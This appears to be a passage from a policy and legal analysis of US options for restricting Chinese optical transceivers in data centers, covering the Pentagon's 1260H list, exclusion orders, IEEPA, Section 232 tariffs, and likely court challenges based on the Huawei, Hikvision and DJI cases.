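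Congress was involved in the Huawei case almost from the start. It named the companies in section 889, created the Covered List, funded the removals and endorsed the bar on new authorizations. Executive officials would impose a transceiver ban under general powers that Congress granted earlier, without dedicated funding. This would be much faster, but the ban would also be easier to trade away. Trump began bargaining over the ZTE denial order about a month after Commerce activated it, and Commerce lifted it two months later, whereas section 889 remains in force after eight years.

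Some members of Congress want a larger role again. In September 2026, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill to give Congress more oversight of the Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). They may think the government has been too lenient rather than too harsh. In August, a House investigation had found gaps in efforts to remove Chinese telecom risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

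Substitutes for Huawei equipment were relatively easy to find. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung already sold complete mobile networks, and the rural carriers' orders were small compared with their worldwide business. Even so, a third of the carriers still reporting in 2026 had trouble getting equipment. Standard formats make each transceiver much easier to replace than a Huawei radio, but replacements may be scarce because Chinese companies supply most of the world's fastest modules and the buyers who would need alternatives are the largest customers in the market.

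## Purchasing bans, emergency powers and trade law

Only the FCC and the Commerce Department are known to have prepared measures on Chinese data-center equipment. The administration could turn to other laws if it dropped those measures or courts struck them down. The government can refuse to buy Chinese modules, the president can forbid Americans to deal in them, and trade law allows tariffs or limits on imports. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each power.

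| Power | Who must find what | What it can bar | Speed | Modules already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list (section 1260H) and its contracting bans | The Pentagon: a company has ties to China's military or defense industry and operates in the United States | Pentagon contracts with the company and, from June 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products | Innolight is already listed | Unaffected |
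| Exclusion or removal order | Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the director of national intelligence: a supply-chain risk | Federal purchases, and use in federal contract work | Probably months | Can require removal from federal systems |
| IEEPA | The president: an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | Imports, purchases and use by anyone in the country | As little as a day | Uncertain |
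| Section 232 | Commerce, then the president: imports threaten to impair national security | Imports, through duties, quotas or a ban | About a year, or less under an existing finding | Unaffected |
| A new statute | No finding needed | Whatever Congress chooses | Usually months or years | Whatever Congress chooses |

### The Pentagon's list and Innolight

Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the term covers companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with China's military or security bodies. It includes contributors to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces, so a company can qualify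 without making weapons.

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 17 parent companies to its list, including Innolight, Alibaba, Baidu and TP-Link, but not Eoptolink. It had published a similar list in February and immediately withdrawn it without explanation. The June version came a few weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, so the trade truce evidently did not rule out every measure against Chinese technology companies.

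The listing does not stop a private American company from buying Innolight's modules. DLA Piper (2026) describes section 1260H as mainly a disclosure mandate that may lead to action by other agencies, and notes that listed companies can ask the Pentagon to reconsider. The practical restrictions come from later laws that refer to the list:

- Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend certain contracts with a listed company or any company it controls.
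- From June 30, 2027, the same ban will extend to contracts for goods or services that include a listed company's products.
- Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has also been barred from contracting with a company that employs a lobbyist who works for a listed company. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) adds that hiring by a parent or subsidiary counts too.

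The 2027 ban has a large exception that lets the Pentagon buy finished items and components containing a listed company's parts. The Pentagon could probably buy an American switch with Innolight modules inside, for example, though it could not buy the modules on their own. It could probably also keep renting cloud servers that depend on the modules, since they would stay in the cloud company's building. Congress has been stricter with three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. From December 2027, a separate law will restrict federal purchases of electronics that contain their chips.

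The lobbying rule may matter more to the transceiver debate than the purchasing bans do. If a Washington firm represents Innolight, the firm's other clients could lose their Pentagon contracts, so Innolight will struggle to find a firm. That leaves mostly Innolight's American customers to argue against a ban.

The listing also has a minor effect on FCC approvals. Innolight can no longer use its own laboratories for the testing that supports a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), though it can hire an independent laboratory.

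Section 1260H concerns a company's ties, so a listing is not a finding that its equipment is dangerous, which a Covered List entry would need. Morrison Foerster also warns that listed companies face a higher risk of Treasury sanctions on their securities. Those sanctions would stop Americans from trading Innolight's shares, but not from buying its transceivers.

### Exclusion orders and private data centers

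The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend excluding a product or supplier from federal purchasing or removing it from federal systems. The secretary of homeland security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for military systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. The company normally receives notice of the recommendation and has 30 days to respond.

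The law covers information technology and telecommunications equipment in general, so its coverage does not depend on whether a transceiver can route or inspect data. Since December 2023, a standard contract clause has required contractors to check a government website for exclusion orders and to keep the excluded products out of their contract work. Subcontractors must also comply.

The government has rarely used this power. The director of national intelligence issued the first public order in September 2025, almost seven years after the law passed, excluding products from Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

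An order against Innolight would make cloud companies keep its modules out of the systems they use for federal work. It would not affect their other data centers if they kept those separate from the federal systems. Section 889 goes further because its second ban covers anything a contractor uses in its business, but that law does not name Innolight. None of these purchasing rules binds a data center whose owner has no federal business.

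An exclusion order might be more useful as a first step, because the council is one of the bodies whose determinations can put equipment on the Covered List. If its recommendation also found that Innolight's modules posed an unacceptable national security risk, the FCC could use that finding to block new models for private buyers too.

### What IEEPA lets a president block

The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules are based on IEEPA, but a president can also use the act directly, without Commerce's reviews and response periods. To do so, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad and declare a national emergency. The 2019 emergency over information technology is still in force, so an order on transceivers could probably rely on it.

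The president can then "prevent or prohibit" the import, purchase, transfer or use of property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has any interest. He could, for example, forbid anyone in the United States to import, buy or install transceivers from Chinese-controlled companies. The order could take effect the same day and cover both old and new models, including modules that arrive inside a switch, whether or not a module needs FCC authorization.

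A president could go further and block Innolight's property. Americans would then need a license from the Treasury Department to deal with the company at all. That would cut off its supply of American chips and lasers, as an Entity List designation would. An order limited to imports and purchases would hurt American suppliers less.

The act also allows licenses, which would work like the FCC's exemptions. A general license could give data centers a year to change suppliers, or let them keep buying spare parts.

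An order to remove modules already installed in American data centers would have a weaker legal basis than an order to stop buying them. Innolight clearly has an interest in a module it is selling, but it may have none in one that a cloud company paid for two years ago. The government could argue that Innolight still owns the firmware and only licenses it to the buyer, but whether that is true would depend on the sales contracts.

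The closest precedent concerns the power grid. In May 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to restrict foreign-adversary equipment in the bulk power system, and that December the Energy Department barred utilities serving critical defense sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended the ban in January 2021, a few days after it took effect, and the Energy Department revoked it in April. A president can act quickly under IEEPA, but a successor can reverse the action just as quickly, and so can the same president if he wants a trade deal.

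Officials have reportedly chosen the FCC instead, probably more for diplomatic than legal reasons, since an IEEPA order against Chinese transceivers would carry Trump's own signature.

### The Supreme Court on bans and tariffs

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The case concerned duties that Trump had placed on imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it. Congress listed nine verbs in the relevant clause of IEEPA, and none refers to duties or raising revenue.

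The ruling gives much more support to import bans. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs. The majority gave "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples of what the act allows, and cited a 2001 order that blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone.

The government had argued that a president who can prohibit imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress listed, because they raise money for the Treasury. That answer left the power to prohibit imports intact. The main dissent objected to this result. In a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, it noted that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose "quotas or even total embargoes" on a country's imports.

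These remarks are strong evidence of how the justices read the act, but the case did not involve an import ban, and the Court expressly declined to define the full limits of the power to "regulate" importation. A transceiver ban could rely on the word "prohibit" instead.

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic importance. They stressed that the tariffs involved Congress's power to tax and that no president had previously used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Neither point applies to a ban on one type of equipment.

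The ruling limits how a president could soften an IEEPA ban. He could exempt some suppliers or delay the start date. But if he banned Chinese modules and then charged importers 25% of the modules' value for a license, a court would probably treat the fee as a tariff.

### Section 232 and the semiconductor tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that threaten to impair national security. The Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product pose such a threat, consults the Pentagon, and reports to the president within 270 days. If Commerce finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and normally another 15 days to act.

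Section 232 lets the president "adjust" imports, and presidents have read that power broadly. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld license fees on imported oil under the law. President Carter used it to ban Iranian oil in 1979, and President Reagan used it to ban Libyan crude in 1982. In 2018 President Trump imposed quotas on South Korean steel. Section 232 could therefore support a complete ban on Chinese transceivers as well as a duty.

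It also suits the argument about dependence better than the other laws do, because officials must consider how the country's economic welfare affects its security. They would not need to show that a module could spy on anyone or switch itself off. According to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Commerce found that semiconductor imports posed a threat largely because the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. China's share of transceiver production would support a similar finding.

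Commerce opened the semiconductor investigation on April 1, 2025 and sent Trump its report on December 22, just inside the deadline. On January 14, 2026, Trump announced a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them, but exempted imports for several uses, including American data centers. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely free of the duty.

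Transceivers are outside this tariff even without the exemption. The duty applies only to goods in three tariff categories for computers and their parts, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Customs officials put transceivers in 8517.62, which covers network equipment, in rulings on Cisco's pluggable modules (CBP, *The tariff classification of small form-factor pluggable transceivers from China*, 2018) and on a 100G module (CBP, *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China*). The duty is also limited to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). Officials wrote those ranges to cover AI processors.

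A second phase could change this. Commerce's finding covers semiconductors and their "derivative products", and a transceiver is largely a package of chips and semiconductor lasers, so Trump could plausibly add transceivers without a new investigation. The January proclamation already raised the possibility of broader duties, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September, Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, still planned a broad tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States.

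Officials have not decided whether data centers will keep their exemption. Commerce was due to update Trump on the data-center chip market by July 1, and Stan found in late August that the update had not been published. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) said in October that the exemption was still under review. CCIA wants the administration to extend the exemption to all data-center equipment and to facilities below 100 megawatts, which do not qualify now.

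### Other trade powers

The administration is also preparing tariffs under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. On November 25 it proposed duties on major trading partners over alleged excess manufacturing capacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). The proposal excludes semiconductors and other goods already subject to section 232, as well as IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. Transceivers may qualify for the IT equipment exclusion, depending on the tariff codes in the annex.

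Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a more unusual option, allows duties of up to 50% on goods from countries that discriminate against American commerce, and a ban on their goods if the discrimination continues. Newsroom America, relaying a bulletin from the logistics company Flexport, reported that the White House used it in September 2026 to ban certain Canadian goods, including large motorcycles and wine. A transceiver ban under Section 338 would need a finding that China discriminates against American commerce, which has little to do with data-center security.

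The same outlet reported in October that a section 232 investigation into robotics had ended with an instruction to negotiate instead of a tariff. By then the FCC had blocked new foreign-made mobile robots. The administration was evidently willing to restrict a product through the FCC without imposing tariffs, and it could do the same with transceivers.

### A tariff, a quota or a ban

A tariff would mainly address the cost of moving production. One equipment vendor put the extra cost of American-made transceivers at about 25%, so a 25% duty on imports would roughly offset it. Buyers would then have a reason to sign long contracts with American factories, and those factories could raise money to expand.

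In the short term, however, cloud companies would probably pay the duty and keep buying from Innolight, because its competitors cannot yet supply enough modules. A tariff would also do nothing about hidden firmware. If officials believe Beijing could use these modules to shut down American data centers, it makes little sense to allow the modules in with an additional 25% duty.

A duty on Chinese goods would also not cover Innolight's modules from Southeast Asia, and neither would an FCC entry limited to China. A duty on modules from every country would raise the price of Coherent's imports. Officials would need a separate tariff code for modules, because 8517.62 covers switches and routers as well. Even with a separate code, a module installed in a switch would normally enter under the switch's classification.

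A quota would control dependence more directly. Officials could allow Chinese modules at their 2026 volume for one year, then cut the limit by a quarter each year. Other suppliers would know how much demand was coming, and data centers would avoid a sudden shortage. Unlike the reported FCC draft, a quota would cover current models as well as new ones. Its main weakness is that officials would have to choose the right numbers in a market that has been doubling every year. A limit based on 2026 sales could become very tight by 2028.

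The effects of tariffs are uncertain. In June, CCIA, which represents technology companies that would pay such duties, estimated that a 25% chip tariff on data centers would cost the country about $90 billion a year. By October, its estimate for chips and servers was about $180 billion, after it updated the investment figures and moved the forecast period to 2027–2031. Transceivers are a much smaller expense than servers, so a duty on them alone would cost far less.

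### What Congress could add

No federal statute bars private data centers from using Chinese transceivers. Among the 2026 proposals, the House defense bill's provision on humanoid robots does not cover transceivers. The September bill on oversight of the Covered List would not itself ban Chinese equipment, though it could affect how the government makes or reviews a transceiver listing.

If Congress passes something stronger, it will most likely use the defense authorization act, which it passes every year and has used for most of its restrictions on Chinese technology. One model is the set of biotechnology provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which WilmerHale summarizes. They will stop recipients of federal contracts, grants and loans from using that money to buy equipment from certain companies. A similar rule for transceivers would cover a data center built with a federal loan, but not one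 that relied entirely on private money.

To cover private data centers generally, Congress would have to restrict sales or use directly. It did something similar in 2024, when it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. A transceiver law could name the product, define Chinese control and set a realistic deadline, which would avoid most of the problems with the FCC's definitions.

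A ban passed by Congress would be harder to repeal than an executive order, but it would still depend on the president to enforce it. After the TikTok law took effect in January 2025, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while he negotiated a sale.

### A private data center with no federal contracts

Suppose an AI company in Texas with no federal contracts, grants or loans wants to buy 10,000 of Innolight's 1.6T modules at a hypothetical price of $1,000 each. It can order them from Innolight's factory in Thailand or buy them from an American distributor that has already imported and paid for them. The table shows how each power would affect these purchases, leaving aside the FCC and Commerce rules.

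| Measure | Order from Thailand | Distributor's stock in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Innolight's place on the Pentagon list | Allowed | Allowed |
| Federal exclusion order against Innolight | Allowed | Allowed |
| Current semiconductor tariff | Allowed, with no duty under it | Allowed |
| New 25% tariff on transceivers from all countries | Allowed, but costs $2.5 million more | Allowed |
| Section 232 quota on transceivers from all countries | Allowed until the quota is full | Allowed |
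| Section 232 ban on transceivers made in China | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 232 ban on transceivers from all countries | Blocked | Allowed |
| IEEPA order against buying or importing Innolight's modules | Blocked | Uncertain |

Under the measures in force in early December 2026, the company could place either order. No purchasing ban would stop it, because the company sells nothing to the government. A worldwide section 232 ban would stop the shipment from Thailand, but it would also stop Coherent's imports unless officials exempted them.

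Only the IEEPA order could block Innolight's shipment without also blocking those of its foreign competitors. The order's effect on the distributor's stock would depend on whether Innolight still had a legal interest in modules it had already sold. If the order did not cover those modules, the buyer could purchase what was left in the warehouse, but the distributor could not restock.

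## How courts would judge the ban

Courts have upheld most of the FCC's measures against Chinese companies, but those cases concerned companies that officials or Congress had named. No court appears to have ruled on a listing based on where a product is made. A challenge to a transceiver listing would raise several questions that judges have avoided, and courts could take years to answer them.

### Who could sue, and when

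Challenges to FCC orders go straight to a federal court of appeals. Under the Hobbs Act, a company has 60 days from a final order to file a petition, either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it is based. Amazon and Microsoft could use the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast.

The petitioner must show that the order harms it. A Chinese manufacturer would lose sales of new models. An American importer would have an even more direct case, because it normally issues the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) and the listing would forbid that. A cloud company could show that it had planned to buy a blocked model, though it might not want to sue an administration whose goodwill it needs. A trade group could sue on its members' behalf instead. Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* reported in October 2026 that business groups were openly objecting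 to the FCC's device restrictions, although industry likes most of the agency's deregulation.

Delay is the harder problem for challengers, because the listing would be a staff decision issued by the Bureau. Under 47 U.S.C. 155(c)(7), anyone challenging a staff decision in court must first ask the full Commission to review it. The commissioners have no deadline to answer, as the law firm Wiley points out in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), and the listing normally stays in force while they decide.

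Challenging an FCC listing can take years. DJI's *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) cites China Unicom's American arm, which in October 2022 asked the FCC to reconsider its listing and was refused 31 months later, in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took almost 17 months to rule on the FCC's November 2022 order. If a challenge to a January 2027 transceiver listing took as long at both stages, the ruling would come in early 2031, well after 3.2T modules arrive.

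Two other routes might be quicker. A company can ask a court to order the FCC to decide. In October 2026 the D.C. Circuit told the FCC to respond to such a request about a Philadelphia television license, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. Courts rarely grant these requests, and usually only after a long delay. A company could also wait for the commissioners to write the listing's definitions into the FCC's permanent rules, as they have proposed for drones and routers, and then petition a court directly against that order. But the court might review only the definitions, not the listing.

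### Huawei and the subsidy bar

In *Huawei v. FCC* (2021), Huawei challenged the FCC's 2019 rule against spending Universal Service Fund money on equipment from companies that threaten national security, as well as the FCC's initial decision that Huawei was such a company. No statute had told the FCC to make judgments like these, and Huawei argued that they belonged to the president and the security agencies.

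The Fifth Circuit took this objection seriously but upheld the rule. It found that Congress had given the FCC broad authority over communications, and that the agency had drawn on the advice of security experts elsewhere in the government. The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed in a later case, quotes the court's conclusion that "[a]ssessing security risks to telecom networks falls in the FCC's wheelhouse". The court did not review the FCC's decision about Huawei because it was not yet final.

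The government would cite this ruling to defend a transceiver listing, but the ruling would offer only limited support. The case concerned how carriers could spend federal subsidies, whereas a transceiver listing would restrict private purchases. The court also deferred to the FCC's reading of its own statute, which courts can no longer do. Finally, the Secure Networks Act leaves it to others to judge the risk from transceivers, so the FCC would not be using its own expertise.

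### Hikvision and the 2022 order

The most important case for the Covered List is the D.C. Circuit's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024). Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese security-camera makers, challenged the 2022 order that ended approvals of covered equipment. They argued that their cameras were neither communications equipment nor "essential" to broadband, as Communications Litigation Today's *Hikvision, Dahua, Government Make Final 'Covered List' Arguments at D.C. Circuit* (2023) reported. A transceiver maker would make much the same argument.

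The court did not decide whether the FCC had misread the Secure Networks Act when it listed the cameras, because it concluded that Congress had since ratified the List. Congress had named both companies in section 889, and the FCC had put their equipment on the List in March 2021. Eight months later, in the Secure Equipment Act, Congress ordered the FCC to stop approving equipment on the List. The judges reasoned that Congress knew what the List contained when it gave that order.

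This reasoning protects only the entries that were on the List in November 2021, so it would not protect a new entry for transceivers. In a footnote, the court declined to say whether Congress had also ratified the FCC's interpretations of the Secure Networks Act, and it expressed no view on the companies' arguments about the FCC's authority under that law.

The companies did win on one point, the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure". The List covers their equipment when customers use it to guard such infrastructure, among other purposes. The FCC had defined the term to include anything "connected to" 16 economic sectors, such as food and agriculture, or 55 national functions, such as supplying water. The companies said this could include coffee shops and dry cleaners. At the hearing, the FCC could not name any infrastructure that its definition left out.

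The court threw out the definition as arbitrary. The FCC had not explained why everything connected to an important sector was itself critical, and companies could not tell what the definition covered. The FCC suggested that they could ask for a ruling when in doubt, but the court called that unworkable.

The FCC adopted a new definition in July 2026, more than two years later. The victory had done little for Hikvision in the meantime, because the FCC still had not approved a plan that would let the company sell new models. A transceiver maker that challenged only the wording of an entry could also win and still be unable to sell new models.

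### Hikvision's second case

Hikvision is also challenging the 2025 order that lets the FCC stop sales of older models, arguing that Congress did not give the agency this power (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The FCC says Hikvision's only claim is that the agency must base equipment authorization decisions on radio interference and cannot consider national security.

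The FCC replies that Congress settled this in the Secure Equipment Act, which expressly left the agency free to adopt rules on revoking older approvals. It also relies on the Communications Act, which directs the agency to regulate devices in the public interest and lists national defense among its purposes. In April 2026, the FCC also argued that Hikvision had no right to sue because the order only created a procedure and had not yet harmed the company. The agency used that procedure against Hikvision's equipment three months later, though courts normally judge harm as of the date a case begins.

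At a hearing in early October, the judges did not seem persuaded by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. No decision had appeared by early December 2026.

The outcome matters for transceivers because most use an SDoC, which involves no application for the FCC to refuse under the Secure Equipment Act. If the court holds that the Communications Act lets the FCC weigh national security, that gap will hardly matter. If it upholds the order only under the Secure Equipment Act, transceiver makers can still argue that the Act doesn't reach devices that use an SDoC.

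### DJI's petition

DJI challenged its listing in the Ninth Circuit on February 20, 2026. Its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its statutory authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026) describes the Fifth Amendment claim as a due process claim, meaning one about the right to fair treatment before the government takes away property or liberty.

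DJI wrote to five senior officials in March 2025, offering to let any agency inspect its products. DJI says it never got an answer and that the determination behind the listing neither named it nor analyzed any of its drones. The FCC also set aside approvals that 14 DJI products had received less than 30 days before the listing took effect. DJI expects to lose about $700 million in 2026 from those products and another $860 million from 25 new models it cannot launch.

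The government has not yet had to defend the listing in detail. The FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the court has no jurisdiction because the listing is not final while DJI's request for reconsideration is pending, and because the full Commission had not ruled on the listing. The motion also says that the FCC had to list whatever the determination covered, and that the determination included DJI's equipment by referring to the statute that names the company.

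DJI replied that a ban with immediate effect is final in any ordinary sense. It said that section 155(c)(7) requires a company to file for review by the full Commission but not to wait for an answer, because otherwise the FCC could avoid the courts forever by doing nothing. The Secure Networks Act requires "the Commission" to place equipment on the List, so DJI also argued that if the Bureau's decision doesn't count as the Commission's, the Bureau had no power to make it. Finally, DJI argued that staff who can ban whole categories of products without review would need a formal appointment under the Constitution, which the Bureau's staff do not have.

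The government has the better argument about timing. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that a pending request for reconsideration makes an order nonfinal. DJI asked the court only to hold the case for six months, which suggests it accepted that it might have to wait. The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, but the commissioners could probably fix the problem by voting to approve the listing themselves.

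A transceiver company could improve on DJI's approach by skipping reconsideration and applying directly to the full Commission, as the drone maker Autel did. It would then have to argue only about whether it must wait for the Commission's decision before suing. The D.C. Circuit has said that companies must wait, but DJI argues that the Ninth Circuit is free to disagree, so a West Coast company might have a better chance there.

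DJI's request was still pending at the FCC in June, when *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026) invited comments on a security report DJI had submitted about two of its drone systems. The comment period ended on August 28. Neither the FCC nor the Ninth Circuit appears to have ruled since.

Even a ruling on the merits of DJI's listing might not settle much for transceivers. Congress named DJI in section 1709 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, so a court could uphold the listing under that law without deciding whether the FCC can list products by where they are produced.

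Autel, which Congress also named, raises that question more directly. The FCC's *Procedures and Other Requirements Regarding Petition for Reconsideration Filed by SZ DJI* (2026) quotes Autel's objection to an industry-wide listing "untethered to any entity-specific determination". But Autel has taken its case only to the FCC, so no court can consider the objection yet.

### Two kinds of deference

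For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it since. Older rulings that relied on deference, such as *Huawei*, remain valid for the specific actions they upheld.

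Courts also defer to the executive branch on national security, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. In *Hikvision*, the D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier opinion that said the court could not "second-guess" the FCC's view that Chinese access to certain information was a threat. Judges have no intelligence staff and are reluctant to decide how dangerous a foreign company is.

The two principles mostly apply to different questions. A court would probably defer on whether a Chinese transceiver is dangerous, which is a security judgment, but it would decide for itself whether the transceiver is "communications equipment," because that depends on what Congress wrote. The Secure Networks Act separates these questions unusually clearly, because bodies outside the FCC judge the risk and the FCC applies the definitions.

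The principles conflict when the government argues that security concerns should also determine what an unclear statute means. The *Hikvision* court came close to accepting this argument, saying that any ambiguity in the law was a reason to defer to the executive branch's security judgments. But it ruled almost three months before *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision also suggests that invoking an emergency does not entitle the government to a broad reading of a statute.

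*Loper Bright* requires courts to interpret the law for themselves, but they may still agree with the FCC, and Chinese companies have lost cases since that ruling. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to revoke China Unicom's license to operate in the United States, even though no statute expressly gave the agency that power.

### Is a part inside a private data center "communications equipment"?

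A cloud company could argue that a module linking two racks of AI processors does not meet the Act's requirement that equipment be "essential" to broadband. It would add that a court should interpret the statute for itself and reject the FCC's definition, which omits the word "essential."

The government's best reply is that the Act describes kinds of equipment, and broadband carriers could not run their networks without optical transceivers. The FCC also adopted its definition after public comment in 2020, the year Congress passed the Act, and *Loper Bright* allows courts to respect a reading with that history. This reply is much stronger for transceivers than for Hikvision's cameras, which broadband networks don't need.

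A court would probably uphold an entry covering transceivers in general. An entry limited to data centers would be much easier to challenge, because it would single out the modules with the weakest connection to broadband. A court could also uphold a general entry but exclude designs that carriers do not use, such as optics built into the processors of an AI cluster.

Challengers have a related argument about the capability test, because a transceiver entry would probably have to rely on the catch-all capability C. Courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless, and Huawei objected to the FCC's broad reading of C on that ground. The government can answer that Congress wrote "or" between the three capabilities and that the words of C are plain.

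### Can officials list a product by where it is made?

Under section 2, equipment belongs on the List if it is "produced or provided by any entity" and the equipment from "such entity" poses an unacceptable risk. The natural reading is that officials look at a producer and decide whether its equipment is dangerous. A listing based on place of production doesn't depend on who the producer is. Under the inverter model, a transceiver Coherent makes in Thailand would be an unacceptable risk, but the same design assembled by Coherent in Texas from enough American parts would not be.

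The List's history supports this objection. Every entry before the drone listing identified equipment or services by the company that produced or provided them, and the FCC has proposed separate rules for entries that name a company and entries that do not. A court that gives weight to early and consistent interpretations would find that the FCC's earlier practice favors the challenger.

The government would stress the word "any" and argue that if officials find transceivers from every foreign factory too risky, they have made a finding about each company that runs one. Federal law generally treats singular words in a statute as including the plural, so "such entity" can mean many entities. The Act requires a "specific" determination but does not say that it must name a company. The government could add that Congress wanted the List to keep up with new threats, which would be difficult if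 officials had to name each new brand or subsidiary.

Both readings are plausible, but the challenger's fits the text better. The government's reading requires a court to assume that officials have judged companies they may never have heard of. The challenger's reading looks like the strongest argument against the listing that Reuters's sources described. Accepting it would also cast doubt on the drone, router, inverter and robot entries, so a judge might hesitate. Other judges might see the growing number of such entries as a reason to stop the practice.

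### Does an unnamed interagency body qualify?

A challenger could argue that neither the public nor a court can check whether a body has "appropriate national security expertise" if its members' names are unpublished. The Act's example, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, has members and duties set by statute, which suggests Congress had standing institutions in mind.

This argument is weak, because the Act accepts "any" executive branch interagency body with the right expertise. Courts usually presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and the government could give a judge the names in confidence. Officials could also avoid the dispute by having the Department of Homeland Security make the same finding under its own name.

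### Must there be evidence about transceivers in particular?

A court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency did not explain it reasonably. The public record includes no attack through a transceiver, and a determination might offer little beyond general statements about Chinese law and supply chains. A challenger would argue that such statements are not a "specific determination" about transceivers.

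A ruling on a different list suggests that courts expect some explanation from the government. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defense industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The court also said that the lower court should not have relied on the unclassified record alone, so classified evidence may still support the Pentagon.

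A transceiver determination would probably avoid that problem, because recent Covered List determinations have come with several pages of published reasons. Courts also accept that security decisions involve predictions, and officials do not have to wait for an attack before acting.

The more dangerous version of the argument is that the evidence doesn't fit the ban. If the determination describes Chinese sabotage but the entry also covers modules from Japan and Thailand, a judge could ask why those modules are dangerous, much as the *Hikvision* judges asked which infrastructure was not critical. Exemptions for trusted suppliers would help, especially if they took effect at the same time as the listing. It would also help to state clearly that dependence on any foreign country is itself the risk, but the government would then have to explain why relying on an ally threatens national security.

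It is also unclear who would have to defend the evidence in court. The FCC says it only carries out the determination and cannot review it. If a court reviewed only the FCC's part, nobody would check the finding behind the ban, and judges generally dislike that result. A company could try going to a trial court to sue the officials who made the determination. But it would have to show that a temporary body convened by the White House is an "agency" that the law allows it to sue, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency.

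### Is public comment required?

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. A ban on new models from every foreign factory looks like a rule, and the FCC would adopt it without taking any. A challenger could point out that the FCC still makes choices when it lists a product, since it must decide whether the product is communications equipment and has one of the three capabilities. The inverter entry needed a new definition within a month, so comments might well have helped.

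The FCC would answer that it took comments in 2020 on how it would add products to the List, and that it now has no discretion in applying those rules. The inverter correction arguably supports this, because the new definition came from the Department of War and the FCC could not have written it alone. The law also exempts military and foreign affairs functions and urgent cases, although urgency would be hard to claim after months of press reports about the draft.

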